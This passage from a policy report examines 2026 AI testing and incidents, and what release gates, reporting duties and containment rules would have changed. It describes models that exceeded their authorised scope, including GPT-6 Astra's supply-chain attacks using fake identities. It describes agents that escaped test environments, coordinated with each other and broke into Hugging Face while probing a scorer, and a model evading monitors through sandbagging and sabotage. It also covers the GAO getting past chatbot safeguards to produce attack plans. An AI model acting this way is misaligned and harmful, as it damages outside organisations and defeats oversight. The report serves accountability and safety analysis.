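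CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work took place but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements. The figures for the success rate and the speed of the repair therefore come only from OpenAI.

This product security flaw was dangerous to users but far from a catastrophe. Neither OpenAI's earlier checks nor CAISI's early access had caught it, so a mandate for outside testing only before release would have ended the testing too soon to find it.

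### Two opposite results on GPT-6 Astra

The best public case for independent testing is AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran a simulated security exercise with the cyber filters switched off to see whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target depends on. The exercise did not call for such an attack. GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

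Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how the model picked a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented identities to submit it under. The model first submitted harmless contributions to build trust, then used other invented identities to post supportive comments. The simulated reviewer accepted the malicious code.

AISI then explicitly told the model to stay within a list of local systems, but it still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

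OpenAI's tests had suggested the opposite. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, OpenAI built traps around the hardest tasks from that evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to, and calls it the company's most aligned model to date.

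| Test, with cyber safeguards not blocking the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model tried to attack the surrounding security systems | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: the model completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The new model appeared much safer than the old one in one test and more dangerous in the other. This may be partly because OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI's percentages count completed attacks. A more skilled model would therefore score worse with AISI even if it were no more willing to attack. Skill can't fully explain the difference, because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than its predecessors.

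The tests also used different temptations. OpenAI built its test around a failure it already knew about and was working to prevent. Six days after the launch, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the test related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI drew on past incidents too, and warns that testers must also spot failures that no earlier model has shown.

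AISI's main reservation about the result is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers it "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards are designed to block such attacks, so the 29.2% figure does not predict what would happen when customers use the model.

AISI ran its tests before the public release, but OpenAI's overview of the launch doesn't attribute any safeguard to them. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, and AISI published its account on 28 September. Gooding's article on the launch, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, had already covered part of the story. A reporting duty would at least have given officials both results to compare before the release.

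### Zero Energy

AISI measures how well a model can hack by itself on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The range requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also took over Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck.

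AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range designed to be much harder, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the model to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

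The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for corporate work, management and research, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers have automated protection. The model started on a machine with network access but no login details. Its only instruction was to recover the stored password data of the research domain's chief administrator account, which would give it control of the domain's Windows systems.

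| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports these figures and adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this range, because a true rate below about 78% would give less than a 5% chance of such a streak.

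The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their success rate. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

It also set out many caveats, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists. The most important are these:

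- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

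AISI wanted to know whether a model could get into a hardened network from outside, but because of the router mistake, the models in effect began with a foothold inside it, though without login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". The next version of the test will cover both starting points.

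The test also differed from reality in smaller ways. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one had no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

Some of these differences made the test harder than real life. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over a share of British company networks on their own. The Straits Times'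 *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI considers its findings a minimum, because better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve on them.

AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on the range between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. AISI and the NCSC published the results and their advice on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The delay probably did not affect OpenAI's decision, because the company gave the model its "Critical" cyber rating at launch. It mattered more to the organisations that had to defend themselves, because they got the official warning after the model was on sale.

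### When developers held back

Three release decisions in 2026 are the main evidence that developers will restrain themselves without a federal mandate. In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The company sold no general version until June, when it released Fable 5, a limited version of a newer Mythos model.

OpenAI made the second decision after finding that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

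In further tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. While working on those, the model found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

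OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It trained the model to refuse more cyber requests, which raised the refusal rate on OpenAI's jailbreak tests to 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also added monitoring that can stop a task. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

An outside test might have given the model a lower risk rating. The security company Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the capabilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's stricter verdict looks right given Zero Energy. A mandate that replaced the developer's judgement with a single outside assessment could have led to a worse outcome here.

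The third decision set the company back the most. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had seen in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after it had planned to release a new flagship.

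These decisions refute the claim that competition always makes companies ignore a bad result. They are weaker evidence that law is unnecessary, because both companies had legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards at the Critical level. The EU had also gained its enforcement powers in August, and OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in. These three cases cannot show how the companies would have behaved with no framework law and no recent scandal.

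No one outside OpenAI had to agree that its safeguards were good enough before it released GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI system card discloses that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI judged that its other protections outweighed this and released the model. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI stood to profit from the release.

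One company's restraint also gains little time if its rivals are close behind. According to gentic.news, AISI reported within weeks of its Mythos Preview results that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on expert hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete The Last Ones.

### Developers missing from the record

All the cases above involve OpenAI or Anthropic, which signed the first American testing agreements and publish more about their models than most developers do. Tom's Hardware reported in May that every major American frontier laboratory now takes part in voluntary government testing before release, but the five companies it names do not include Meta. An agreement also doesn't show which models a company has handed over, how early, or with which safeguards removed.

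AISI's record has a similar gap. Judging by their titles, its blog posts up to late October 2026 include evaluations of particular models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, but none of a model from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. AISI has research partnerships with the first two, and its comparisons of several models may include some of theirs. The Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI. AISI plans to test other companies' models on the range, but nobody knows yet whether they could solve it too.

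A company that tests less will have fewer alarming results to announce and fewer reasons to delay a release. If a company reports no such results or delays, its models could be less capable, it could have found dangers and dealt with them quietly, or it could never have looked hard. Outsiders who rely on voluntary disclosure can't tell which of these is true.

Outsiders can test a model without the developer's permission once its weights are published. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July and concluded that it was less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models. But testing a model after its weights are published is too late to stop the release if the model proves dangerous. If the developer of a closed model declines to cooperate, outsiders may never test it with the safeguards removed.

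### Early access for defenders

A limited release is supposed to let defenders fix their systems before attackers can get a comparable model. Anthropic released Mythos this way through Project Glasswing, an initiative with technology companies to secure critical software.

American intelligence agencies also took part in testing Mythos. The model identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, an unnamed official told the Associated Press in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner had claimed at a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's account is more cautious, since finding a weakness within hours doesn't mean exploiting it within hours. On either account, the agencies learned of serious weaknesses before the model was generally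 available.

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. It first gave the model's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards in the general version to slow or stop some legitimate security work at launch.

The benefit of limited release depends on who gets access, which the developer currently decides. Giving access to a large software company protects many others, because the company can repair a product that thousands of organisations use. A hospital with old equipment and an unusual configuration needs somebody to examine its own network, so limited release does little for it unless the developer gives access to the hospital or to a security firm that works for it.

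### What a longer compulsory review would have changed

OpenAI warned on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level and began releasing it 27 days later. A compulsory 30-day review that started with the warning would have delayed the release by three days. A 90-day review, the period in the draft order that Trump declined to sign in May, would have delayed it until about 5 November.

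A longer review would mainly have given AISI and OpenAI time to resolve the conflict between their results. AISI could have published its supply-chain findings well before the release, and OpenAI could have trained the model against the behaviour and invited AISI to test it again, as the two had done with the biological safeguards. But even 90 days might not have been enough for the Zero Energy range, because a longer review adds little if testers have no test that is hard enough. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the range in the second week of November and says the range was solved the first time it was used.

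For GPT-6.2 Astra, a 30-day review starting with AISI's tests on 10 November would have delayed the launch by about three weeks. The NCSC's advice would have appeared nine days before the release instead of two weeks after it. But the delay would not have kept the capability off the market, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September and could also solve the range. Customers would only have waited longer for a faster and cheaper version.

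An episode in June 2026 is the nearest thing to evidence on the harm done by withholding a model. Ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, his administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a potential security issue. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, but objected that the concern didn't justify the measure. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the directive. According to the Associated Press, they argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so the directive took a tool from defenders while adversaries kept advancing.

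The signatories included people from companies that use such tools, and they described a sudden withdrawal, which disrupts work more than an expected delay. Officials improvised the restriction within days, which suggests that a country without a release gate does not necessarily leave developers alone. A statutory review with published grounds and deadlines could have been easier for the company and its customers to plan around.

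A 90-day review would also use up much of closed models' lead over open models, which Haigh expects to match Astra's hacking ability in 2027. Organisations without early access could not use the closed model on their own systems during the review. More testing would create more opportunities for accidents like the one in AISI's *Incident Report*, where agents under test acted against real people and organisations.

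Much of what the NCSC recommends requires no access to a frontier model. It tells organisations to patch flaws within hours, disconnect systems that don't need the internet and rehearse their response to an attack. They could start during a review, provided the government published its warning at the beginning rather than the end.

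## Incidents and covert tests of what went unnoticed

Most of the loss-of-control incidents that became public in 2026 happened while someone was training or testing an AI model. Agents left the environments built to contain them and reached the computers of companies, governments and charities that had no part in the work. A rule that applies only at release does little to prevent such incidents. Several also went unnoticed for days or weeks, even by the company running the agents.

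### Dates and delays

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester learned of it | When those affected learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By 30 September |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and learned its source on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
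| Agents in AISI's tests | July | – | – | By 5 August |
| Meta's agents and outside systems | By August | By August | – | By August |
| An OpenAI training run and an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | – | By 25 September |
| Gemini agents run by Trajectory Labs, and Epoch AI | 20 October | – | Epoch AI noticed the activity itself | By 16 November |

The Australian case has the longest known delay. An OpenAI agent reached the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the agent accessed nonpublic files and wrote others to an internal government server. Australia opened a forensic investigation.

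A strict reporting deadline could have cut that 84-day delay by 40 days at most. The deadlines in the California and New York laws run from the moment a developer learns of an incident, and OpenAI didn't learn of this one until August, when at least 44 days had passed. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time before that.

In the Hugging Face case, a deadline of this kind would have saved almost no time. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it linked the attack to its own agents. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

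Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency. When another breakout occurred four days later, it informed the public within about five days. No statute required this faster disclosure, but California's attorney general had opened a formal investigation of the company the same month.

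### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. In its technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- On 8 May, an agent in training tried and failed to get internet access for a task it couldn't finish without it.
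- By 26 May, agents had got online without permission. An internal team noticed this around the same time, and saw agents leaving messages for one another.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared software service. They took it offline.
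- On 7 July, cyber evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to the benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

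The break-in began 46 days after the unauthorised internet access of 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Somebody at OpenAI therefore had important information in May that the people who could have acted on it didn't understand until much later.

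A legal duty to report escapes might have helped, because someone would have had to decide in May whether this was an escape. But it might also have changed nothing, since the staff on call in June knew far more about the evaluation than an official would have learned from a short report, and they let it continue.

A rule requiring developers to contain their agents is more directly relevant to the failure. It could, for example, make a company stop a run after unauthorised internet access and restart it only with a senior person's approval. Even this might not have prevented the attack, since the agents found another way out after OpenAI shut down the compromised service on 5 July and blocked the flaws it had found.

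The September breakout exposed a different weakness, the lack of an automatic stop, which delayed the response. According to California's complaint, as IBTimes UK summarises it, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

### Why a release gate would not have applied

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, so it would never have reached a release gate. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but a test of the finished product might not have revealed the danger. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's production set-up could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If the company's own figure is roughly right, ordinary customers were much safer than Hugging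 Face was.

Testing one agent at a time could also have missed the behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. By cooperating, agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, and some put their own task at risk by running experiments to get information for the group.

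OpenAI invited in Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose account of why the agents attacked differs from the company's. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online so that they could cheat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how its work is marked. An official who received only OpenAI's report would not have seen the outside researchers' explanation.

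The investigation also shows the limits of access by invitation. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions. But the earlier incidents in training were out of scope, as was how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. As a result, nobody independent has published an examination of the missed warnings, which a regulator would probably care about most. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

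METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reports, and suggests starting with narrower inquiries to establish basic facts. With a legal right to investigate, investigators would not need a company's invitation, but they would still depend on its staff to find and explain the records.

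### California's lawsuit

Existing law only partly covers internal use. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but lawyers could argue over whether it applied to the attack.

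The state instead used older, more general laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. No court has ruled on the allegations.

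OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point, but a problem shared across the industry is also a reason for a rule that covers every laboratory.

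The suit shows that a government with few AI laws can still sue a developer after an incident. The penalties may not be much of a deterrent. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, so 80 incidents would cost $400,000 if each counted as one violation. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. An order to make testing safe would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

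Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If he is right, a state that asks for information after an attack gets less than one whose law specifies in advance what a developer must hand over.

### Harm caused by testing

Tests for dangerous capabilities caused several of these incidents. Anthropic's agents broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and dates them to July and August. Those are probably the dates of the disclosures, since Anthropic's breaches began in April.

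Government testers at AISI had the same trouble. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of their 122 runs (about 8%), according to Cross. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. These actions had targets outside the laboratory, unlike GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

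The incident involving Google's model occurred in an experiment run by Trajectory Labs, an outside research company. Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark in question. Within three hours, Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests to a test endpoint it had set up and more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation logs, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

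The Trajectory Labs and Hugging Face incidents both involved impossible tasks. Trajectory Labs set one on purpose. At OpenAI, some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with such tasks. A requirement to check that tasks are solvable would take little effort to meet and might prevent some escapes, but it would rule out deliberate research on how agents respond to failure.

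Opponents of mandates can fairly cite these incidents as evidence that testing is immature. If a law soon required many more organisations to run such tests, some would probably run them badly. Trying harder to bring out a model's full capabilities adds to the danger, because it usually means fewer safeguards and more tools. But the incidents happened under mostly voluntary rules, at leading developers and at one of the most experienced government testers. Governments could set standards for containing agents without requiring anyone to run more tests.

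| Incident | Would a release gate have helped? | Would a duty to report have helped? | Would a duty to contain agents have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, since OpenAI never planned to release the main model | Possibly, if it had covered the escapes in May | Probably |
| Medicare portal | No, if the agent was still in testing | Yes, with notice up to 40 days earlier | Probably |
| Anthropic and Meta | Too late for escapes during testing | Perhaps, with earlier notice | Probably |
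| OpenAI's training run in September | No | Little, since disclosure was already quick | Yes, if it required an automatic stop |
| AISI's tests | No, and a gate could require more tests like these | Only if it covered government testers | Only if it covered government testers |
| Trajectory Labs | No, unless the gate tested for this behaviour | Only if it covered outside laboratories | Only if it covered outside laboratories |

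The last two rows point to a gap in most proposals, which impose duties on large developers even though a small laboratory with access to a powerful model can cause the same kind of incident.

### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, tested AI products already on sale, without telling their makers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked it to study how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok once each. They randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

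GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four platforms tested produced information that someone could use in an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but investigators bypassed these safeguards. GAO did not disclose its prompts, its methods or which platform gave which result.

The US watchdog judged the plans largely viable after doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. However, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one proposed date did not match a scheduled event, and that other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk (2026).

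The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the GAO's trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. Four successes in four tests would happen about 6% of the time even if the true success rate were 50%. The tests are good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards of popular products, but they don't show how often such attempts would succeed.

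Anthropic's more serious objection was that the GAO had not tested what its investigators could have done without AI. The GAO says that the information wasn't new, and that the platforms helped by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. It did not measure the time saved, and told Anthropic that doing so was outside the study's scope. Hong and colleagues' biology trial had a comparison group without AI, but planning an attack with conventional weapons is a different task, so the benefit of AI could be larger or smaller than they estimated.

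OpenAI complained that the GAO had not clearly separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 responses through the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives, but the GAO did not verify that comparison. Google said that its models had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, said that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the paid American accounts the GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The lower risk of paid accounts is weak reassurance, since an attacker can also pay for one.

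### Why earlier testing did not prevent the failures

The companies told the GAO that they continually test their systems, and Google described what it requires before a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with federal testers, but Google and xAI joined that programme only after the GAO's tests in April (Rozen and Godoy, *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests*).

Part of the explanation is that developers test mainly for the dangers their safety frameworks concentrate on, such as biological weapons and advanced hacking. A bomb in a vehicle or an attack on a substation can kill people or cut off power, but may fall far below the thresholds for catastrophic harm that trigger the strongest safeguards.

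Developers also release models knowing that some users will defeat the safeguards. Anthropic told the GAO that it uses several protections because it assumes any single one can fail. OpenAI launched its 2025 models knowing that universal jailbreaks were still possible. A company may find this weakness in testing before release and reasonably decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Small weaknesses in a safeguard matter more when a user keeps trying. According to the GAO's Kevin Walsh, one company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and found that its model had refused about a third, redirected another third towards something less harmful and given benign answers to the rest. The investigators still got what they wanted. A hypothetical safeguard that stops 99% of dangerous requests would let at least one of 300 independent attempts through about 95% of the time, yet a developer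 that measured only the refusal rate would consider it very good.

Walsh added that working out the motive behind a question is beyond current technology. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with their phishing example.

The GAO therefore did not reveal a missed capability in the usual sense, and more capability tests would probably have changed little. A release gate could have kept these models off the market only by requiring safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer has shown it can build. Monitoring for misuse after release seems more promising, but the companies did it poorly here. One suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

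Developers can't decline covert tests or prepare for them, as they can with voluntary ones. Covert testing also covers the whole product, including account monitoring. But the GAO published its results about seven months after the tests, and by then the companies had changed their models and safeguards.

Gunmen also used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to authorities cited by ABC News. In September, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, ABC News reports. The shootings and the GAO's tests don't establish how much AI helped the attackers, since people planned such attacks long before it existed.

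### Unreported cases and the missing comparison

None of these incidents caused a catastrophe. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The attack shows that agents can escape, cooperate and break into a well-run company without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of mass harm, because these agents were trying to get a better score on a test and came nowhere near causing harm on that scale.

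Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. In September, Cross counted five known cases at three companies. By mid-November, OpenAI alone had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators about more than 80, according to California's complaint. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. These totals can't be added or compared, because a "security incident" may be much less serious than a loss of control, and not all of the cases OpenAI described to investigators were successful attacks.

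A duty to report incidents would raise the number of known incidents, perhaps sharply, even if the danger stayed the same. To calculate a rate, officials would also need to know how many agents each company runs and for how long. OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The incidents also lack a comparison group, because the same few companies sell their models in America, Britain and the European Union. An escape in one of their laboratories therefore can't be attributed to a strict or a lenient regime. OpenAI was already subject to California's framework law, one of the strictest in America, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack doesn't show what happens without regulation. It also doesn't show that stricter rules fail, because California's law set no standard for containing agents during tests.

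## What developers disclose with and without legal duties

Outsiders often learn of incidents late, but developers routinely publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. Researchers have scored these documents as the rules changed. If legal duties make companies more open, the documents should become more detailed when a law takes effect and less detailed when one lapses. Several American companies published more detailed frameworks as new laws approached. Other measures of openness fell over roughly the same period, and either change is hard to attribute to the law.

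### Scores for voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, to share information about dangers and to protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each one.

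The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety at the leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments.

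Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results, because the other five companies each scored at most two-thirds, which limits the average to about 21%.

The main objection to the study is that only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. A zero may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, and companies have good reasons not to reveal how they protect a model's weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their scoring was generous elsewhere, giving full marks for watermarking to companies that make no images or audio. The study also can't show what the commitments achieved, because it has no scores from before the companies made them.

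*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about their main models, from the sources of training data to the effects on the economy. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

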